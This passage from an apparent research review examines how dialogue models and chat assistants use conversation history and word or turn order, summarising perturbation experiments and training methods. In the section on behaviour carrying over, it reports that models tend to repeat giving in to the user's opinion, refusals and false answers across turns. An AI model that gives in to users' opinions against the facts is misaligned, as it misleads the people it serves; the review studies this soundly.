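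On ESConv, removing the turns that had prompted the reply hardly raised BlenderBot's perplexity, but removing the other turns nearly doubled it. A model that ignored the history would have been unaffected by either removal. BlenderBot did use the history, but its predictions seemed to depend mostly on turns that had not prompted the reply. Strengthening the influence of the whole history might help a model that ignores it, but could make BlenderBot's problem worse.

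The comparison is uneven, however, because most replies had only one or two causes. Removing everything else left a very short history, unlike those in the fine-tuning data. In the equal-number control (the last column), BlenderBot's perplexity on ESConv rose to only 13.13, which did not differ significantly from 12.35. When Feng and colleagues overwrote the turns with padding tokens instead of deleting them, perplexity was higher for the causes (12.81) than for the others (12.10). Perplexity therefore provides little evidence that BlenderBot relied more on an average irrelevant turn than on a relevant one.

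The gap in BLEU remained after the control, at 0.86 against 0.48, so BlenderBot's own replies changed more without the irrelevant turns. DialoGPT showed the gap in both scores, but with a perplexity of 400, it predicted the human replies so badly that small differences are hard to interpret.

The high BLEU scores without the causes are puzzling. The latest turn was a cause of the reply in over 80% of cases on ESConv and over 95% on MSC, so removing the causes usually meant removing the turn that the model had to answer. In the 2019 experiment, removing the latest turn was the most harmful of the ten perturbations for the plain LSTM on DailyDialog, yet here most replies barely changed. The explanation could be mundane, such as software that cuts off the end of a long history to fit the model's input limit. This would be worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about how these models weigh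 different turns.

A turn that did not prompt the reply may still help to predict it, for instance by showing how the supporter usually writes. Training rewards a model for using this information, even if a person would not base a reply on it.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues proposed a classifier that estimates whether a reply depends on an earlier turn, given the latest turn. They used it to filter the histories before training and to choose among several candidate replies. People rated the resulting replies as more relevant, informative and fluent than the baselines' replies. Because the method changed both the histories and the choice of reply, this result alone does not show how much the filtering contributed.

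### When the order should not matter

Dialogue models often receive a list of background facts along with the conversation, and unlike the turns, these facts have no natural order. "I have a dog" and "I love baseball" describe the same person whichever comes first. Su and colleagues put four or five such facts before the conversation history and measured how strongly the replies followed from the fact in each position, averaged over 50 random orders. They tested GPT-2 and its 2018 predecessor, GPT, on Persona Chat and on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations based on facts from Wikipedia.

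GPT's replies followed most closely from whichever fact came last, while GPT-2 favoured earlier positions. The effect was modest but consistent, with a gap of 0.02 to 0.09 between the best and worst positions on scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The preferred positions stayed the same when the facts were reordered, so the content of the facts cannot explain the effect.

In the models' normal input, the position numbers run through the whole list of facts. Su and colleagues restarted the numbering at zero for each fact, so that no fact came first or last. This reduced the gap for GPT-2 in all eight combinations of dataset, training method and number of facts, but for GPT it increased the gap in three of the eight. GPT's perplexity also rose, perhaps because it was not pretrained with this numbering.

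*Towards Robust Personalized Dialogue Generation via Order-Insensitive Representation Regularization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a second study of this problem, reports far larger effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, on Persona Chat. They describe "severe performance fluctuations" of 29.4% for GPT-2 and 83.2% for BART when the order of the persona sentences changes. For each conversation, they tried all possible orders (120 for five sentences) and kept the highest and lowest BLEU-1 scores, which count single words shared with the human reply. The highest scores averaged 16.79 for GPT-2 and 28.17 for BART, and the lowest averaged 11.85 and 4.73. The percentages therefore compare the best and worst orders for each conversation, rather than one order with another across the test set.

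This procedure can produce a large gap even if no order is better than any other overall. Suppose order A scores 20 and order B scores 10 in one conversation, and the reverse in the next. Each order averages 15, but choosing the best order for each conversation gives an average of 20, and choosing the worst gives 10. Chen and colleagues' results are close to this situation. When they ran each model 100 times with randomly shuffled personas, the order changed individual replies but hardly affected average quality. The average score stayed close to 15, with a standard deviation across runs of only about 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.11 for BART.

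Some of the gap could even come from chance, because the models sampled their replies at random, and the best of 120 random replies will beat the worst. A further experiment helps to check this. Chen and colleagues trained both models to make the same predictions whatever the order, using the loss

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, p) + \gamma\, D\bigl[P_\theta(y \mid x, p),\; P_\theta(y \mid x, p')\bigr]$$

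where $p$ is the persona, $p'$ the same persona in shuffled order, $D$ a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $\gamma$ the weight of the penalty. This training cut GPT-2's gap from 29% to 5%, which it could hardly have done if random sampling had been the main cause. BART's gap fell only from 83% to 78%, so chance may explain much more of it.

These models were sensitive to the order of sentences that have no meaningful order. Sensitivity to position therefore does not prove that a model uses the structure of a conversation. This also applies to the models that were sensitive to the turn shuffle in 2019.

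Early systems for conversational question answering, where a user asks a series of questions about a passage and the system marks each answer in the text, relied more obviously on position. In *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, Chiang, Ye and Chen (2020) studied models that also received the location of the previous answer. On QuAC, a standard dataset, FlowQA reached an F1 of 64.4 with the full conversation and 54.1 without it. A version given the location of the previous answer, but not the text of that answer or the earlier questions, reached 62.4, which is about 80% of the improvement gained from the full conversation.

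The shortcut worked because consecutive answers in QuAC are usually close together. When Chiang and colleagues repeated the previous answer in the passage, which pushed the next answer further away without changing the meaning, FlowQA's F1 fell to 53.3. Asked for other interesting facts from a passage about the actor Gary Oldman, the model answered with the repeated sentence. Performance dropped about twice as much on follow-up questions as on other questions, although follow-up questions should depend most on the conversation. On another dataset, CoQA, removing the location at test time made almost no difference to FlowQA's performance.

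### Instructions spread over several turns

Today's assistants can follow much longer conversations, but they do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and supplies the numbers later. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting gets three hours instead of the correct five.

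The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents. Spreading an instruction over several turns lowered performance by an average of 39%. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording and lost information do not explain the drop.

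The models became much less consistent when instructions arrived in pieces over several turns. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even with the randomness in word choice at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's scores varied by around 30 points when the pieces arrived one at a time, compared with 2.8 points when the instructions were complete. The models often attempted a full answer too early and then stuck to it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those between.

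Two further conditions tested whether repeating the information would help. The table gives average scores over four of the tasks.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
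| One piece per turn, then a final message listing all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The most informative row is the last, where the final message contained everything in the single-message list. GPT-4o should have scored at least 90.9 by ignoring the rest of the conversation, but it scored 76.6. The earlier turns had therefore lowered its score, and forgetting was not the only problem. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues report that telling the models to expect an incomplete, multi-turn conversation improved performance by only about 1%.

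These conversations are artificial, and nearly every turn adds something necessary. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and did not use it to estimate how often real users have this problem.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

In a conversation with an assistant, the harm could come from the user's messages or from the assistant's own replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* separated the two in 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 answered the user's messages with the full history and with several reduced ones, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each reduced history as with the full one.

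| What remained of the history | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a lenient standard, since it includes cases where the full history was better by a small but significant margin. The assistant replies in the history also came from the original conversations, not from the models being tested. In a variant where each model saw its own replies, the user's messages alone were often enough.

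So little history was needed partly because 36.4% of the later messages were largely self-contained. Users often finish with one question and then ask an unrelated one in the same chat. Many other messages referred only to the previous exchange.

The model's earlier replies sometimes caused errors in later ones. One user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when its earlier reply was in the history, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed. A language model that classified GPT-5.2's answers flagged such carry-over in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%).

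To find out whether any long text would have this effect, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All the carry-over they had flagged in the three main categories disappeared. But this was close to inevitable, because an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there. The control does not establish that the new answers were free of other errors. (GPT-5.2 once apologised for the filler text, as if it had written it.)

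Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, scored the final answers directly. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on the split-up instructions of Laban and colleagues. All five models scored lower when the instructions arrived in pieces, with drops ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for Luna to 22.4 for Qwen. The researchers then replayed the user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged".

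Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 13.3 on writing code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. DeepSeek lost 14.9 points overall, while the other four models gained. In a smaller sample, the gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, so the improvement did not come from shortening the history.

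Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Individual replacements improved the score in 31.5% of cases, made no difference in 57.6% and lowered it in 10.8%. The effect depended very little on how far the reply was from the end of the conversation.

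The 63.7% probably overstates the influence of the replies. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly on the first attempt, and replacing about six replies in each gave it about six new attempts. Results also varied between identical runs. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Replaying the unedited conversations equally often would show how many would have improved anyway.

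### Behaviour that carries over

Earlier replies may also influence later ones when the questions are independent. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) joined separate test questions into conversations and recorded whether, in each answer, the model made a false statement, refused the request or gave in to the user's opinion. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it occurs again after an answer that showed it to the probability that it stays absent after an answer that didn't. If the previous answer makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability $p$ each time, and the sum is $p + (1-p) = 1$. A sum above 1 means that the behaviour tends to persist.

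For three open models, the averages were about 1.6 for refusals, 1.1 to 1.3 for giving in to the user and 1.1 for false answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 for giving in and false answers. The most recent answer mattered most, but the two before it also had some influence.

However, Simhi and colleagues had arranged the questions so that each was similar to the one before. A model with no memory would also tend to refuse several dangerous requests in a row, or get several obscure questions wrong. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions were in random order, as one would expect under either explanation.

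A better test kept the question fixed and varied whether the model had refused or answered the previous one. Llama-3.1-8B refused 44% of a set of sensitive requests after a refusal and 27% after an answer. The history did influence the model, but these rates correspond to a sum of 1.17. On the other set of sensitive requests, the sum was only 1.05. Much of the original 1.6 may therefore come from similar questions rather than from the model's earlier answers.

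### How history can be both dispensable and misleading

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that assistants can do without most of a conversation, while Laban and colleagues found that a conversation can make assistants' answers much worse. Both results make sense if we consider the user's messages and the assistant's replies separately. The user's messages contain the requirements. The replies often add little that the model could not work out again, and the model may build on any premature answer or invented detail in them.

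Requirements from earlier messages matter in real conversations too. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from a public one for phrases that express requirements, such as a budget or a location. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the public ones, an earlier message contained a type of requirement that was missing from the last one. For example, a user might ask for a light laptop under $900 and end with "Which is better?" Tannenbaum did not test whether the assistants' answers would be worse without the earlier messages, but the poor results with no history at all suggest that they often would be.

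Averaging scores also helps explain why the findings seem to conflict. Li and colleagues' experiment includes 1,924 conversations in which the final answer was either right or wrong. Replacing the earlier replies corrected 303 wrong answers and made 195 right ones wrong. The success rate rose by less than 6 percentage points, but the outcome changed in 26% of the conversations. Some of these changes will be due to chance, but a history that helps in some conversations and misleads in others can look unnecessary when the results are averaged.

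This is a reason to choose what to keep. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues) condenses the history automatically while the conversation continues. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* instead trained a classifier to decide, for each message, whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in its context. This retained over 99% of the performance with the full history, but still used 87% of the tokens. Many of the replies may be unnecessary, but it seems hard to tell in advance which ones.

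## Training models to respond to order

If ignoring word order makes a dialogue model's replies worse, training the model to respond to order should improve them. Researchers have tried this since 2019. Given a scrambled sentence, some methods train the model to restore the word order, others to stop predicting the original reply, and others to reject the sentence.

### Recovering shuffled words and turns

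Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Simple and Effective Model for Multi-turn Response Generation*, took the 2019 result as their starting point. They used a very small transformer, with one attention layer in the encoder and one in the decoder, and gave it four extra tasks during training:

1. Shuffle the words of one turn and predict the original word at each position.
2. Shuffle the turns and predict the original position of each.
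3. Hide 15% of the words in every turn and predict them.
4. Hide a whole turn and predict its words.

For the first task, let $w_1, \dots, w_k$ be the original words of the turn and $\bar{U}$ the shuffled turn. The loss is

$$L_{\text{word order}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(w_i \mid \bar{U})$$

If "buy a coat" becomes "coat buy a", the encoder's vector at the first position, where it now reads "coat", has to give "buy" a high probability. The total loss is the usual loss on the reply plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the four task losses. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 over 30 passes through the data, so the model ends by training on replies alone. (On the large Ubuntu dataset, training stopped before the end of the first pass, so the extra tasks kept nearly their full weight.)

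The model had a lower perplexity than all five baselines on DailyDialog, Persona Chat and Ubuntu. The strongest baseline, ReCoSa, had five to seven times as many parameters. Annotators compared replies in 500 conversations from each dataset. They preferred the new model's reply to ReCoSa's in 34% to 39% of cases and ReCoSa's in 22% to 29%. But the two networks differ in design, and nobody rated the same network with and without the extra tasks. That comparison exists only for automatic scores, such as perplexity:

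| Tasks in training | DailyDialog | Persona Chat | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.60 | 33.23 | 40.94 |
| All except word order | 41.53 | 35.06 | 48.57 |
| All except turn order | 38.69 | 33.24 | 52.04 |
| All except hidden words | 38.37 | 34.74 | 47.02 |
| All except hidden turns | 39.06 | 33.49 | 42.48 |
| None | 46.58 | 37.16 | 57.32 |

Recovering word order was the most useful task on DailyDialog and Persona Chat. Recovering turn order was the most useful on Ubuntu but made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

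Word-order recovery may help a model without improving its use of order, because the task trains the encoder to predict the words of the conversation. That is a lot of extra training in English for a network that otherwise learns only from replies. The four tasks together lowered the perplexity of a recurrent network by 10% to 11%, compared with 11% to 29% for the transformer. If the tasks worked only by reducing insensitivity to order, the recurrent network should have gained less, because order is built into its calculation. But on Persona Chat the two gained about equally.

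Adding layers had a similar effect to adding tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that transformers with four to seven encoder layers, trained only to generate replies, matched the small model trained with the extra tasks. The tasks also helped less as the researchers added layers.

They did not repeat the 2019 perturbation test, and its results would have been hard to predict. A model that had learned to restore shuffled turns might react less to shuffled words than it did before.

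### Order tasks and other extra tasks

Later studies make it easier to separate the effect of order from that of additional training. *DialogBERT* (Gu, Yoo and Ha, 2020) used one transformer to convert each turn into a vector and a second to combine these vectors. As an extra task, the model either sorted shuffled turns or predicted the vector of a hidden turn. *An Empirical Study of Multitask Learning to Improve Open Domain Dialogue Systems* (Farahani and Johansson, 2023) fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 with similar tasks, either detecting altered tokens or recovering the originals.

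The table shows how much each task changed perplexity on DailyDialog, so a negative number is an improvement. For Zhao and colleagues' model, each task's effect is measured with the other three tasks in place. In the detection version of the masking task, synonyms and antonyms replaced the original words.

| Model and task | Order | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, words | -7.1% | +0.6% |
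| Zhao and colleagues, turns | -0.2% | -1.2% |
| Gu and colleagues, turns | -6.0% | -4.6% |
| GPT-2 small, detection | -0.2% | +0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, detection | -3.7% | -1.9% |
| GPT-2 small, recovery | +1.3% | +3.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, recovery | -1.5% | +2.0% |

The order task did better than the masking task in six of the seven rows, so training on order may have a benefit of its own, but the advantage is not reliable. On MultiWOZ, Gu and colleagues got a slightly lower perplexity with masking (4.96) than with sorting (5.00). On Persona Chat, each of the turn-order tasks changed GPT-2's perplexity by less than half a percent.

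How the model has to report the order also matters. When Gu and colleagues had it pick the correct arrangement from a list of every possible one, its perplexity on DailyDialog was 23.85, compared with 22.16 for the model without any extra task.

Farahani and Johansson describe their improvements as small but consistent. This overstates the results of the turn-order tasks, which all lowered BLEU on DailyDialog, including the one that most improved the medium model's perplexity. Farahani and Johansson had no human ratings, and Gu and colleagues had them only for comparisons with other models.

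A test on a different kind of output also suggests that much of the benefit of learning to reorder turns is not specific to order. In *Improved Goal Oriented Dialogue via Utterance Generation and Look Ahead*, Ben-David, Carmeli and Anaby-Tavor (2021) trained the pretrained encoder-decoder T5 to recognise what a customer wants. On a large public dataset, the model's accuracy was 73.6% without extra tasks, 75.8% when it also learned to reorder shuffled turns, and 76.2% when it instead learned to generate the customer's next message. Both tasks used thousands of additional unlabelled conversations, which may account for much of the gain.

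### Rewards for turn order and a repeat of the 2019 test

Wu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Self-Supervised Dialogue Learning*, trained a detector to judge whether three exchanges from a conversation were in the right order, and it was correct 85.6% of the time. They then gave the dialogue model a higher reward when its reply made a misplaced exchange easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training of the same kind of recurrent network. The method gave lower perplexity on DailyDialog (44.28 against 47.69) and Ubuntu (57.82 against 62.56) but higher perplexity on Persona Chat (47.90 against 42.51).

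Hao, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Enhanced Dialogue Generation*, came closest to testing whether a cure for insensitivity improves replies. They took the three models of the 2019 experiment with the same settings, added a ranking task, and repeated some of the perturbations. In the ranking task, the model reads the first $i$ turns and has to pick the next one, $u_{i+1}$, from all the later turns of the history. With $q$ as the vector for the turns so far, the loss is

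$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \frac{e^{f(q,\,u_{i+1})}}{\sum_{t>i} e^{f(q,\,u_t)}}$$

On Persona Chat, the transformer trained with the ranking task reacted more strongly to most of five perturbations of whole turns. Its perplexity on intact histories fell from 40.48 to 39.46, with the largest gain in conversations of more than 15 turns. Three annotators compared its replies with those of the unmodified transformer for 200 histories, and found them more relevant in 35% of cases and less relevant in 5%. The ranking task is the only difference between the two models, so this is evidence that greater sensitivity to turn order can go with better replies. The benefit was much smaller for ReCoSa, where the new model's reply was judged more relevant in 21% of cases and less relevant in 19%. The transformer's replies also became less varied with the ranking task, and one repeated the sentence "I love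 country music."

It is less clear that the transformer learned how conversations develop. In the published formula, the score is a weighted sum, $f(q, u) = a \cdot q + b \cdot u + c$. The term $a \cdot q$ is therefore the same for every candidate and cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{a \cdot q + b \cdot u_{i+1} + c}}{\sum_{t>i} e^{a \cdot q + b \cdot u_t + c}} = \frac{e^{b \cdot u_{i+1}}}{\sum_{t>i} e^{b \cdot u_t}}$$

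If the code follows this formula, the model cannot use the earlier turns to choose the next one. The best it can do is give each turn a vector that indicates how early it came. A transformer can get this from its position embeddings, because the history is still in its original order. Hao and colleagues plotted the vectors and found that those for turns with the same number formed tight clusters, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the flow of the conversation. One would also expect these clusters if the model had only learned to number the turns. Numbering the turns may be useful, for instance to find the turn that needs an answer, but the model can do it without understanding what anybody said.

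### Rewarding replies that depend on the history

Inverse adversarial training, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2021, works on the reply directly. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give the same output when somebody tampers with the input. The inverse version teaches it to give a different one. For a reply $Y$, an intact history $X$ and a perturbed history $X'$, the reward is

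$$R = \log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X')$$

and the penalty, with a margin $M$, is

$$\min(0,\; R - M)$$

Training raises the probability of the reply given the intact history in proportion to the reward. It lowers the probability given the perturbed history in proportion to the size of the penalty, which works much like the max-margin term of Niu and Bansal. Suppose the margin is 1 and the model assigns these log-probabilities to three replies in the clothes shop:

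| Reply | Intact | Perturbed | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a red one with a collar?" | -12.0 | -15.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "How much is it?" | -6.0 | -6.2 | 0.2 | -0.8 |
| "Thank you." | -4.0 | -3.9 | -0.1 | -1.1 |

Training encourages the first reply 15 times as strongly as the second, and makes the third less probable even with the intact history. This helps against dull replies. But "How much is it?" is a good question to ask in a shop, and it gets a low reward only because the customer's words, in any order, are enough to predict it.

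Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on DailyDialog and an LSTM on film subtitles, perturbing both words and whole turns. On DailyDialog, the average increase in perplexity under perturbation went from 2.71 with ordinary training to 3.69 with theirs, and on the subtitles from 1.94 to 2.37. The DailyDialog figures have standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.65 over five runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Training also used the same kinds of perturbation as the test.

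The human ratings are more encouraging. Twenty graduate students chatted with each DailyDialog model and rated it from 1 to 5. Consistency with the conversation rose from 2.69 to 3.05, diversity from 3.05 to 3.34 and fluency from 2.83 to 3.02. In a separate round, consistency was 3.02 for the full method, 2.84 without word-level perturbations and 2.71 without turn-level perturbations.

Both kinds of perturbation seem to help, but neither result isolates the effect of order, because each kind includes deletions and random replacements as well as shuffles. The improvement may have come mainly from discouraging dull replies. If a perturbation destroyed everything in the history, the reward would measure how much more probable the history makes the reply. Earlier methods for discouraging dull replies used a similar quantity.

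### Labelling scrambled text as invalid

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, applied a simpler idea to classifiers and question-answering models:

1. Copy examples from the training data and shuffle their single words, pairs of words or groups of three.
2. Label the shuffled copies "invalid", and add this label to the answers the model can give.
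3. Train on equal numbers of intact and shuffled examples with the usual loss.

The method made the models highly sensitive to word order. In tests of entailment, grammar and reading comprehension, they flagged at least 97.9% of the inputs whose words had been shuffled individually, and wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 3.15% of the intact ones. Their accuracy on intact text stayed about the same, with no general improvement, which bears on the idea that sensitivity to word order improves performance.

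A model could achieve all this by learning to recognize scrambled text, without using sentence structure to find its answers. One way to check is to test it on pairs of well-formed sentences whose shared words are misleading. "The judge near the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept" in that order, but does not imply that the lawyer slept. On non-entailed pairs of this type, training raised the entailment model's accuracy from 0.6% to 38.1%. When the misleading words formed a complete phrase or clause of the first sentence, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. The training therefore transferred to well-formed sentences, but the model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

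In another experiment, Al-Negheimish and colleagues trained BERT to recognise scrambled Wikipedia sentences and then built it into a question-answering model without the "invalid" option. That model gave the same answers to shuffled questions as before. BERT had learned to detect scrambling, but the model did not use this ability when its task did not require it.

The method also partly failed on a test where the model chooses the most plausible ending to a short scene. Although the model had been trained to notice disorder, shuffling the opening sentence still made little difference, probably because a model can choose the right ending 60% of the time without that sentence.

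No published study has tested Forced Invalidation on dialogue or repeated the 2019 experiment with it. Its most natural use in a chatbot might be to trigger a question such as "What do you mean?"

### The cost for mistyped and non-native messages

None of these studies tested messages from people who type carelessly or are still learning the language. A model that learns to restore word order should cope better with "I want buy to a coat", while one that learns to reject disorder may reject it instead of answering. Such rejection can extend to text that is only partly scrambled. Al-Negheimish and colleagues counted any order other than the original as invalid, and their models flagged more than 92% of inputs even when groups of three words stayed together.

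Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about inverse adversarial training. When they replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased whole turns, perplexity on DailyDialog rose by 0.77 for the model trained this way and by 0.75 for the ordinary model. The method therefore did not make the model noticeably more sensitive to harmless rewording. But these edits produce normal sentences, while the training includes word shuffles that look much like a learner's mistakes, and it teaches the model to abandon the reply it would otherwise have given.

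Niu and Bansal improved their model by training it on swapped words, but this taught it to ignore order, as did Chen and colleagues' training on shuffled personas. A sensible training method would have to distinguish changes of order that alter the meaning from those that don't, and a random shuffle can produce both kinds.

### Large language models since 2025

No published method since 2025 appears to train a large chat model to change its reply when the order of the conversation changes. Developers mostly rely on next-word prediction. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes it as the preferred pretraining objective and sentence-order prediction as an auxiliary one. Next-word prediction may be enough to teach models a good deal about order, as He and colleagues' results with pretraining suggest.

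In the most closely related training tasks, the model learns to restore scrambled text. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) includes a task in which the model restores a text with 5% to 10% of its words shuffled. *Language Re-generation* (2026) fine-tunes separate GPT-2 models to undo different kinds of scrambling, but does so to study how hard recovery is rather than to improve replies.

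*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), by contrast, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the words shuffled, then tested the resulting models on intact benchmarks. Models trained on heavily shuffled instructions often did well, and the one trained on fully shuffled instructions sometimes beat the one trained on normal instructions. The paper suggests that the noise keeps a model from depending on particular phrasings. Llama had already learned English word order in pretraining, so the result does not show that order is useless, but it casts doubt on the idea that more sensitivity to order is always better.
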